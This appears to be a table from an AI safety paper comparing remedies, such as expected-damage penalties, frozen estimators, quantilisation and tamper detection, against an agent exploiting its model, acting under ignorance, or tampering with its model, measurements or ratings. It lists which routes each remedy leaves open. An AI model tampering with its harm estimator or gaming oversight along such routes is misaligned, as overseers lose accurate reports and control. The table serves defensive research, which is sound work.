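In this table, "closed" means the agent gains nothing by that route if the conditions in the second column hold. "Narrowed" means the remedy limits the gain or prevents only some cases, and "open" means the remedy has little or no effect.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Model exploitation | Ignorance or unpredictability | Model tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising expected damage | Reasonable probabilities for every harmful outcome | Open | Closed | Open |
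| Scoring plans with the present model | A fixed λ, and an overseer who doesn't act on the model's predictions | Open | Open | Closed |
| Freezing and protecting the estimator | Access controls that hold, and inputs that task training can't change | Open | Open | Closed |
| Uncertainty margins, including ensembles | At least one model that predicts the damage, or a margin that grows in unfamiliar situations | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open |
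| Quantilisation | A reference policy that very rarely does harm | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| A separate predictor | A predictor that the agent can't alter | Open | Open | Closed |
| A price set from measured cost, as in CA-MAMBA | Prompt and honest measurements, and predictions that give harmful actions some cost | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight | A safe fallback, an observable loss, and outside evaluators that score harmful actions differently from the fallback | Narrowed | Narrowed | Closed for the agent's own model |
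| Detecting measurement tampering | Trusted examples that teach the detector to recognise new kinds of tampering | Open | Open | Narrowed, for measurements only |
| Decoupled approval | People who can foresee consequences, and tampering that affects every rating equally | Open | Open | Narrowed, for ratings only |
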